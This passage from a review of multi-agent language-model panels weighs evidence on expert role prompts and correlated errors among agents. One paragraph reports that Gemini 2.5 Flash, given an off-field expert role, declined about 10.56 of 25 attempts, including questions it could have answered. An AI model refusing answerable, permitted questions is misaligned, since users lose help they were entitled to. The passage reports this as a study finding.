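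The larger drop came from removing the task graph, which fits the suspicion that splitting up the task does much of the work. A rough calculation makes the point more sharply. XAgents averages 82.8 over the four sets of tasks and plain GPT-4 averages 71.2. A drop of 16% leaves XAgents at about 70 if it is a percentage of the score, or about 67 if it means percentage points. So a panel with specialists, votes and grades but no task graph does slightly worse than plain GPT-4. The specialists seem to help only once a planner has given them a smaller question. (This assumes that the older scores for plain GPT-4 are a fair baseline.)

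XAgents used the fewest tokens of the multi-agent systems, 29% fewer than AgentNet on Codenames. But its 6,010 tokens per task would be enough for nearly twelve plain answers, or seven with chain-of-thought reasoning. Yang and colleagues mention repeated sampling in their review of earlier work but did not compare XAgents with it. It would be especially easy to test on the logic puzzles, where the answer is a house number and a program can count the votes. Without that comparison, the results do not show whether the panel is a better use of those tokens than asking GPT-4 repeatedly.

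### The Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System

The group tested its later system differently, on questions that come with source material. Yang and colleagues used two general datasets, MultimodalQA and WebQA, and two specialised ones, BioMol-MQA (drugs and proteins) and EHRxQA (health records and chest X-rays). They built the system up in stages, starting with a baseline that extracts information from each type of data and has a language model answer directly. The next stages add information shared across the data types, then repeated extraction with checks for contradictions, and finally "fuzzy reasoning".

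The table shows the F1 score at each stage. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the system finds). Here it combines recall with a measure labelled "accuracy".

| Dataset | Baseline | With shared information | With repeated extraction | With fuzzy reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | 63.05 | 71.34 | 74.01 | 77.58 |
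| WebQA | 51.39 | 57.79 | 62.21 | 64.42 |
| BioMol-MQA | 49.89 | 53.73 | 55.32 | 57.35 |
| EHRxQA | 55.14 | 62.85 | 66.51 | 70.85 |

Fuzzy reasoning improved F1 on every dataset, by 2.0 to 4.3 points. This was 17% to 28% of the total improvement, so most of the gain came from handling the source material better before any specialist answered.

The final stage also makes two changes at once. It adds the domain specialists, with their votes and grades, and it lets each specialist work through a chain of smaller questions. Chains could help without any specialists, particularly on datasets like WebQA whose questions require several steps. The ablation does not test chains with a single general agent, which would separate the two effects.

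The full system did not lead on every dataset either. MAMMQA, a rival that also breaks questions down and combines evidence from different types of data, had a higher F1 on BioMol-MQA (57.87 to 57.35). That dataset supplied the haloperidol example, and its questions should suit a panel of biology, pharmacology and medicine specialists. The fuzzy system led MAMMQA by about two to three points on the other three datasets.

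### Missing supplements and replications

Some of the missing details may be in supplements. The XAgents paper refers to eight appendices, which cover the prompts, the 20 fields, further examples of conflicts between specialists, and results on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. Yang and colleagues state that these results also favour XAgents, which would be interesting because Solo Performance Prompting failed on weaker models. But the public preprint does not include the appendices, and the description of the code repository does not mention them or any logs of results. The preprint on the Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System also lacks its supplement, which reports how the number of rules affects performance and compares the system pairwise with its rivals.

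No independent team appears to have replicated either system's results. The closest work is *AgentInit* (2025), which ran the trivia task on open-source models to compare ways of setting up a team of agents. Some earlier methods performed poorly on those models, possibly because they did not suit them. XAgents should be feasible to replicate, since its code is public and the test data are available from Wang and colleagues' project.

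### Testing the grades alone

To find out what the relevance grades contribute, an experiment has to change the grades and nothing else. It could work like this:

1. Run the specialists once on each question and store their answers.
2. Have the domain analyst grade each specialist's field for that question, and store the grades.
3. Give the same answers to the same fusing agent under three conditions: with the true grades, with shuffled grades and with no grades.
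4. Score every fused answer as right, wrong or missing, and count any false claims that it adds.

The shuffle should reassign grades among the specialists within each question. If the history, engineering and finance specialists have the grades High, Medium and Low, the shuffled version might give them Low, High and Medium. The fusing agent still sees one High, one Medium and one Low, but the grades no longer match the fields. Questions on which every specialist has the same grade cannot contribute to the test, because shuffling leaves them unchanged.

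In the main experiment, the fusing agent should not see the names of the specialists' fields. If it knows that an answer comes from a historian, it can judge whether history is relevant, so removing the grade would take away little information.

Comparing true grades with shuffled ones shows whether it matters which specialist receives which grade. Comparing shuffled grades with none shows whether labels such as "High" affect the fusing agent even when they carry no information. All three conditions use almost the same number of tokens, so extra computation cannot explain a difference.

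The effect may be small. In the earlier calculation with three specialists, the grades could help select the right answer on only 7.2% of questions. Faultless grades would select it on all of these questions and shuffled grades on a third of them, a difference of 4.8 percentage points across all questions. Real grades would achieve less. The experiment therefore needs many questions on which the specialists disagree, and it should compare the conditions question by question, not only by their averages.

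If true and shuffled grades gave equally good results, it could be either because the grades do not identify the better answers or because the fusing agent ignores them. Running the stored answers through a program that applies the votes and grades exactly would help to tell which. If the program did better with true grades than with shuffled ones, the grades would contain useful information that the fusing agent did not use.

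## Whether an expert prompt makes a model more accurate

The designers' first premise is that specialist agents answer questions in their fields better than the base model does. In XAgents, a specialist differs from the base model only in its expert prompt, so the premise depends on whether telling GPT-4 that it is a historian makes it more accurate about history. Most experiments have found that such prompts change accuracy very little. The few larger effects include both improvements and declines.

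### Why a role might help

A model learns from text by both experts and non-experts, and a plain question does not indicate whether it should answer like an expert. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, describe the hoped-for effect of an expert role as knowledge recall, in which the role activates knowledge that the model has but would not otherwise use. This is most plausible for ambiguous questions. For example, "What counts as consideration?" has a technical answer in contract law, and a model told that it is a lawyer is more likely to give that answer.

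The argument for expert prompts requires the model to know the answer already. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), who studied product ideas in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call a role "a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability". Such a cue could help, since Kim and colleagues found that for 62% of wrong answers, some other prompt or setting produced the right one. But a prompt that corrects some answers can make others wrong, so it improves accuracy only if it corrects more than it spoils.

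### Matched and mismatched experts

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, measured that net effect at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions:

- **GPQA Diamond:** 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%.
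- **MMLU-Pro:** 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each.

Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. The expert prompts described the model as a world-class expert in physics, law or another field. Three more prompts gave it a low-knowledge role: a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

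On GPQA, no expert prompt made any model significantly more accurate than the prompt without a role, even when the expert's field matched the question. For a physics question, the researchers compared prompts naming an expert in physics, in an adjacent field (mathematics) and in an unrelated one (economics).

On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert prompt, and there were nine significant losses. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved under all five expert prompts, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so the effect may be specific to that one model. Oddly, the only significant improvement on GPQA came from the young-child role, which added 9.8 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. With dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

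Low-knowledge roles had a clearer effect. The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. So it is much easier to lower a model's accuracy with a role than to raise it. One likely reason is that models are already trained to answer correctly, which leaves an expert prompt little to add.

These results count against large, general gains, but not small ones. The published intervals extend about six points either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed a two-point improvement. The baseline also wasn't completely plain, because its system message already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

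The mismatched experts matter for rule-weighted fusion because it also uses experts from fields that are only moderately relevant. The Hepburn panel at first included a biologist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an expert role outside the question's field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually stating that it lacked the expertise. Such refusals lower accuracy but could help a panel, since a biologist who declines to name a film casts no vote for the wrong one. However, the model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly.

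### How much a matching field is worth

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found much the same in an older study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave 162 roles to open-weight models from four families and asked them 2,410 questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. No role made the models significantly more accurate than they were without one. Roles from the question's field did better than other roles, but only by 0.4 percentage points.

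The best evidence for expert prompts comes from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions in total. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the prompts helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompts describing an expert in a focused field, such as ancient history, improved results on 37% of the tasks and harmed them on none. With Gemma 2 27B, prompts describing an expert in a niche field harmed results on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved.

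Fixed prompts such as "expert in biology" had no significant effect on average. The significant gains came from prompts that a model wrote for each question, which is close to what the domain analyst does in XAgents. Such a prompt can contain a hint, which may account for part of the gain. For example, telling a model that it is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" points it to the relevant mathematics.

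Luz de Araujo and colleagues also estimated that accuracy rises by about 0.2 percentage points when the expert in the prompt comes from a related field instead of an unrelated one, and by about another 0.2 when the expert comes from the right field. The total of about 0.4 points matches the figure in Zheng and colleagues' study. At that rate, a model told to answer as a historian instead of a physicist would get about four more of a thousand history questions right.

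Incidental details can affect accuracy far more than this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that adding a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave 41 roles to small models under 48 combinations of role wording, question format and randomness, and the best role for a task changed with the combination. Even for the largest model, only 47% of the questions that a typical role answered correctly under at least one combination were answered correctly under all 48. An expert role that scores best in one experiment may therefore do so because of the format.

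It is also hard to choose the right role in advance. Zheng and colleagues calculated that picking the best of 162 roles for each question, with the answers already known, would raise accuracy significantly. (Some of that gain is luck, because 162 attempts at a four-option question will often include a right answer.) They then tried several ways of choosing a role without the answers. One, very similar to a domain rule, identified the question's field, correctly 78% of the time, and used the role from that field that had done best on other questions. Most of their methods were only marginally better than picking a role at random.

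### Better style, worse recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU. They wrote each role at three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest prompts and 66.3% with the longest.

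The same prompts improved performance on other tasks. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores conversations out of 10, the long prompts added 0.65 points for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science and engineering, mainly through better structure and format. Scores for writing and role-play, which depend on tone, also improved. On one test, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of malicious requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

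Hu and colleagues attribute this split to the two main stages of training. A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It learns to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests later, during instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that an expert prompt strengthens the behaviour learned in instruction tuning but interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining. This would explain why longer prompts lowered MMLU scores more and improved safety more.

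The 71.6% baseline is close to the score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A separate comparison in the paper covers five models and includes a random role, averaged over 12 prompts. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No role | Random role | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
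| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

All five models lost accuracy, and the matched role was not consistently better than a random one. But the largest losses probably reflect more than poor recall. Llama's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost access to the facts would not score below guessing, so the prompt may have disrupted the answer format. For MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to D, rather than having the models write out answers. The "matched" role for social science was also only a description of a helpful assistant.

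Another result fits poorly with the explanation that instructions interfere with recall. When Hu and colleagues removed Llama's default system message without adding a role, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

The last two models in the table are reasoning models trained on worked solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, every role raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. Hu and colleagues conclude that the added context helps these models by prompting more reasoning, whatever role it describes. A control prompt of the same length that describes no role would test this directly. On MMLU, however, both models lost accuracy.

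Hu and colleagues also built a system, PRISM, to keep the gains from expert prompts without the losses. PRISM has the model answer practice questions with and without an expert role and judge which answer is better. It then trains an add-on to imitate the winning expert answers, and a gate that determines when to use the add-on. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used the add-on for 73% to 78% of safety requests but only about 6% of the factual questions in MMLU, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

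Written answers show a similar pattern. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had another model score the answers out of 5. Accuracy was 4.05 both without a role and with a simple expert prompt, and 4.01 with a role selected to fit the question. The selected role raised the score for expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The answers became longer, with more caveats and technical terms. A fusing agent might therefore favour an answer that sounds more expert but is no more accurate.

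All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the five models in the table have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results are reasonable evidence about XAgents, which ran on GPT-4, but weaker evidence about a panel built on the best models of late 2026.

### Different answers from equally accurate specialists

A panel could be useful even if the first premise is false, because roles may only need to make the answers differ. In the earlier calculation with independent errors, lowering each specialist's accuracy from 80% to 78% would still leave a correct majority on 87.6% of questions, compared with 80% for the plain model. But the roles would have to vary the answers more usefully than repeated sampling does.

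Giving a model different roles changes what it writes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that answers differed more across 162 roles than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in all seven models they tested. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that naming an occupation in a single sentence widened the range of opinions in seven models, but adding demographic details did not consistently widen it further. Although a range of opinions can be valuable in itself, a range of factual answers is valuable only if some specialists are right where others are wrong.

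The evidence that roles improve a group's accuracy is thin:

- In *MARS* (2025), one agent answers and others review the answer. Giving the reviewers roles, such as "conservative" or "aggressive", brought only a marginal gain on MMLU and none on the other tests. Ordinary randomness already varied the reviews.
- *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found no significant relationship between the diversity of a group's roles and its performance.
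- *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) tested single models playing a proponent, an opponent and a mediator on 500 questions about images. They scored 64.8% to 70.2%, just over a point more than the same models with extra randomness instead of roles. A system that mixed different models scored 72.4%.
- Xu and colleagues compared groups of three prompted experts on parts of MMLU-Pro. Lawyers scored 20.8% on law, against 19.2% for the next-best group, and medical experts led on health by 1.5 points. On business questions, the finance experts lost to the mathematicians by 1.1 points.

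The last comparison doesn't include a group without roles, and its gaps are small. If Xu and colleagues used all 1,101 law questions in MMLU-Pro, the standard error of the lawyers' lead is about 1.7 points, slightly more than the lead. In Multi-expert Prompting, however, expert prompts beat plain samples when both were aggregated the same way.

### Specialists with their own information

Human experts differ because each has learned things the others have not. Deng and colleagues call this knowledge partitioning and argue that language models lack it, because training pools the writing of millions of people into one model. Agents with their own documents, tools or training can differ in what they know, unlike agents that differ only in their prompts.

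In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared these two kinds of specialist. They gave GPT-4o-mini data-analysis tasks under four job titles (data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer) and under no title. They then added either an expert's step-by-step procedure or a tool that describes the dataset. The table shows F1 scores for the four classification tasks, with the range across the four job titles.

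| Condition | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No title | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Procedure, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Procedure and job title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and job title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

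The job titles alone made almost no difference. The procedure more than doubled the score on Yelp, and nearly all of that gain appeared even without a job title. The data tool helped a lot on WiFi, where the model needed to know more about the data, but it lowered every score on EU-IT. Extra information therefore helps only when the model lacks it. Orogat and colleagues ran each condition once on a single model, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gains on Yelp and Volkert are too large to be explained that way.

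Agents that run on the same model can still have different knowledge if they are given different documents. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment that distributes passages of evidence among ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. *Fan Out or Relay?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private tables, where whether any of them can answer depends on the rows they exchange. If one agent holds a list of customers and another a list of orders, neither can work out alone which city's customers spend the most, and an expert prompt would not supply the missing table.

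Specialists like these need a different fusion rule. Suppose only the history specialist has a document that dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869, while the engineering and finance specialists both answer 1859 from memory. If the panel counts votes first, it chooses 1859 and discards the only answer based on evidence. A High grade for history would have to override the majority to prevent this. The Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System avoids the problem because its specialists share their background information, but this also means that none of them has a document the others lack.

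## Whether specialists make different mistakes

If expert prompts do little for accuracy, a panel's advantage must depend on the second premise, that specialists make different errors and so rarely agree on a false answer. Many errors do differ in this way, but different language models often make the same mistake. The few direct measurements on copies of one model suggest that giving the copies different roles makes their errors only slightly less alike.

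### When a majority beats its members

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its simplest form, it concerns a question with two possible answers. Each voter is right with probability p, and the voters err independently. A majority of five is right if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

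Majority voting amplifies voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If voters err independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with five voters and 98% with 25. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five voters and 15% with 25.

For a language model, p varies from question to question, so the model's average accuracy does not determine how accurate a vote will be. The table shows three invented models that each get 70% of answers right on two-option questions.

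| How the errors are spread | One answer | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on every question | 70% | 84% |
| Always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| Always right on half the questions, right 40% of the time on the other half | 70% | 66% |

The first model makes only slips, and voting removes almost half of them. The second has only misconceptions, which voting does not reduce. Voting makes the third model less accurate. On the harder half of the questions, this model gives the right answer fairly often but the wrong one more often, so voting discards many of its right answers. With more votes, its accuracy would fall towards 50%.

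Open questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A large enough vote will pick the right answer. If the other 60% goes to a single wrong answer, a large vote will pick that instead. The model is equally accurate in both cases, which is why the premise requires false answers to differ from each other.

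### What averaging leaves behind

The error in a numerical answer can be split into a shared part and an individual part. The Suez Canal is about 193 km long. If a model's answers average 170 km over many attempts, its shared error is −23 km. Three attempts of 160, 165 and 185 km differ from the model's average by −10, −5 and +15 km. These individual errors cancel out when the attempts are averaged, but the result is still 23 km too short, and more attempts would not bring it closer to the true length.

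Let A be the variance of the shared part across questions and B the average variance of the individual part. Leaving aside any bias common to all questions, the average of n answers has an error variance of

A + B/n.

Averaging reduces only the second term. The correlation between the errors of any two answers is r = A/(A + B), and n such answers are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0, five answers count as five. With r = 0.5 they count as 1.7, and no number of answers can count as more than 1/r = 2. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for AI agents that share a base model, and notes that varying their prompts cannot remove an error component common to all of them. (The formula is exact for averages. For votes it is only a rough guide.)

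Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two parts on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using teams of up to 30 copies of one model. They measured errors in orders of magnitude.

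In the median model, shared error accounted for 90.6% of the error variance, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Teams of 30 reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Teammates' errors were nevertheless almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03) once the researchers subtracted the error they shared, measured as the model's average error on each question in the same run of the experiment. When the researchers pooled the runs, the correlation reached 0.65 in one model, because its runs used different versions of the prompt. Keeping specialists apart while they answer therefore can't remove the shared error, which does not come from copying. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged.

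The study also found that single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Some of the difference between models was sampling noise. When Fortuna and Bertalanič first averaged each model's answers to a question, the correlation between models rose to 0.83. Part of this correlation arose because all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but it was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme questions.

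These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, and rough estimation may produce more shared error than recalling a fact. Averaging worked much better on 15 questions about counting objects in containers, where a team of 30 copies of gpt-oss-20b reduced the error by 21.7%. The individual part of the error was larger on those questions, which is when averaging should help.

### Different models, same wrong answers

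In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

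Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were unrelated. On Helm, sharing a company added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. A panel of stronger models may therefore perform worse than their individual scores suggest.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, because good models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

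Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades others. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. A fusing agent that runs on the same base model as its specialists has the same weakness.

A benchmark on Colombian law shows what shared errors do to a vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Every prompt told the model to answer as an expert in Colombian law. Models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (The study does not explain how it calculated this average. Questions on which only one model erred would inflate it if they counted as full agreement.)

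A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. That is true for anyone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat the average model by about ten points. If the models' errors were independent, 15 models with the same average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

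At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers interpret as the models collectively knowing the answer. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a large panel can get a nearly perfect score by guessing when there are few options. At least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Models' errors overlap similarly in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.771, and it rose slightly, to 0.781, when Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.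 Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.771 count as about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives the number as about 1.3, but that is the upper limit at this correlation, however many models are used.

This correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes. Suppose three forecasters all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, all three are off by 50 points in the same direction, though none made a mistake. Still, much of the models' error was avoidable, because the human forecasters on Metaculus were far more accurate. All three models also leaned too far towards "yes", and averaging their forecasts would preserve that error.

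Agents may be most likely to fail together on the questions that matter most for hallucination. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded and failed together much more on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge and common falsehoods, than on MMLU-Pro or two sets of reasoning problems. This overlap was often higher among agents that shared a base model.

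### Choosing members whose errors overlap less

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe shared error with a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool that links separate probabilities into one joint distribution. In the simplest version, model j has a hidden score on each question:

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ.

U is a random number shared by all the models that roughly represents how easy the question is for them. The number ξⱼ is specific to model j, and ρ determines how much U matters. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold set by its overall error rate. If U is very low, most models err together.

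This puts a floor under the panel's error rate. For true-or-false questions and models that are each right with probability α, even an unlimited number of models combined in the best possible way will err with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula has a simple reading: it is the probability that U is low enough for more than half of the models to err.

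Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to 12 models on medical exam questions, which they had converted to true-or-false form. The fitted version closely reproduced how often a given number of models failed together. Typical values of ρ were 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families and 0.7 to 0.8 within a family. For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is 10.5% at ρ = 0.45 and 16.6% at ρ = 0.75. As ρ approaches 1, it approaches 20%, the error rate of a single model. (These are correlations between hidden scores. They are higher than the correlations between the errors themselves, so they don't belong in the effective-number formula.)

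When models share errors, a slightly weaker model from another family can contribute more to a panel than a more accurate one. If errors were independent, the most accurate models would make the best panel. Turkmen and colleagues built panels by repeatedly adding the model that supplied the most new information about the right answer. In one run, this method chose two OpenAI models, then Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Panels of five chosen this way had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Penalising overlap between answers without considering how errors relate did worse, because it added weak models early.

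All these differences are small. In the run above, the best model alone had an error rate of 16.9%, so adding four models probably reduced it by less than a percentage point. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model, but the mixture was not significantly better than the team of copies of the best one. They also tried 4,928 mixtures of their 15 models, and none significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the error depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. The same trade-off between quality and diversity motivates Self-MoA, a method that draws all its answers from one strong model.

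### One model in several roles

The members of a panel of expert prompts all run on the same model, so their errors should overlap at least as much as those of different models in one family. Few studies have measured this overlap directly, and only one of those discussed here compares different roles with repeated use of the same role.

Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, built a system in which a model reads a medical case, creates five relevant specialists and plays all of them. They measured how strongly two agents' errors correlated when the agents had the same role and when they had different roles, keeping the randomness setting fixed.

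*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, in the roles of sceptic, advocate for the claim and domain expert, to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) used 31 roles to judge which of two stories is more like a third. Some roles were "practitioners", such as a literary critic, and others were laypeople, such as a taxi driver.

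The table gives the measured correlations and the number of independent answers that five answers with each correlation would be worth.

| Study | Agents compared | Error correlation | Five answers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coburn and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B | Same medical role | 0.690 | 1.33 |
| | Different medical roles | 0.648 | 1.39 |
| Coburn and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | Same medical role | 0.667 | 1.36 |
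| | Different medical roles | 0.644 | 1.40 |
| Ji, GPT-5.5 Chat | Advocate and domain expert | 0.858 | 1.13 |
| | Sceptic and domain expert | 0.645 | 1.40 |
| | Sceptic and advocate | 0.516 | 1.63 |
| Upravitelev and colleagues | Laypeople | 0.461 | 1.76 |
| | Practitioners | 0.388 | 1.96 |

Coburn and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant to rule-weighted fusion. Different medical roles lowered the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the confidence intervals overlap for both models.

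The earlier example of three specialists, each right 80% of the time, shows how this would affect a vote. Suppose all the correlation comes from misconceptions that every agent shares, and the other errors are independent slips, with four wrong answers equally likely. The last column gives the share of questions on which all three answers differ and one is right, where relevance grades could help.

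| Error correlation | The vote is right | Grades could find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original example) | 89.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.648 (different roles) | 84.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.690 (same role) | 84.3% | 0.7% |

Giving the specialists different roles instead of the same role gains half a percentage point. The relevance grades also have very little effect, because specialists that share most of their errors rarely give three different answers.

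Coburn and colleagues' complete system did better than one would expect from these correlations. With Qwen, it recovered 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.7% for 35 plain answers combined by vote. The task is to list possible diagnoses, so a specialist can help by adding one that the others missed. The agents also discuss each other's lists over several rounds, so the improvement may not come from the roles alone.

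In Ji's study, the sceptic's errors differed most from the others' on two of the six datasets, where their correlation with the advocate's errors was only 0.29 and 0.38. But the sceptic was prompted to require stricter evidence than the advocate, and agents with different standards will err on different claims even if they have the same knowledge. The advocate's errors overlapped heavily with the domain expert's on every dataset (0.67 to 0.93). The agents read each other's arguments before giving a final verdict, which may have increased the overlap if Ji used those verdicts to measure it.

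Ji then tried to improve the roles by rewriting their prompts. Of 120 test questions, 49 were answered incorrectly under the original prompts and all seven rewritten sets. The best rewritten set correctly answered every question that any of the other rewritten sets did, so combining them would not have added any correct answers.

The story roles had the lowest correlations, and voting among all 31 raised accuracy by about three to five points on each of three models. However, Upravitelev and colleagues did not compare them with 31 answers from a single prompt, so random variation between answers may explain much of the gain. Judging whether stories are similar also depends partly on interpretation, so it leaves more room for disagreement than a question about a date. The best eight roles scored 82.0% on the development questions but 70.5% on the test questions, which used new stories. This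 was about the same as all 31 together (70.3%).

Two further studies offer less direct evidence. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, found that three roles on one model produced very similar written reasoning for school maths problems, with an average similarity of 0.888 out of 1. But this score measures wording and topic, and two correct solutions to the same problem should be similar in both. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined copies of a model that tried to read their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Most of the overlap in their errors came from some teammates being harder to read than others. This shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as would be expected if the copies' errors were independent.

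Giving agents different methods may do more than giving them different roles to keep them from making the same errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a mixed-model team its own way of breaking down an estimate, the team's error fell by 4.6%, and the part of the error that the agents shared also shrank. The improvement was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six prompt changes, so the result is tentative. For a question about when the Suez Canal opened, this approach would mean having one agent recall the date directly and another work it out from the start and length of construction, instead of calling one a historian and the other an engineer.

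### Errors that do scatter

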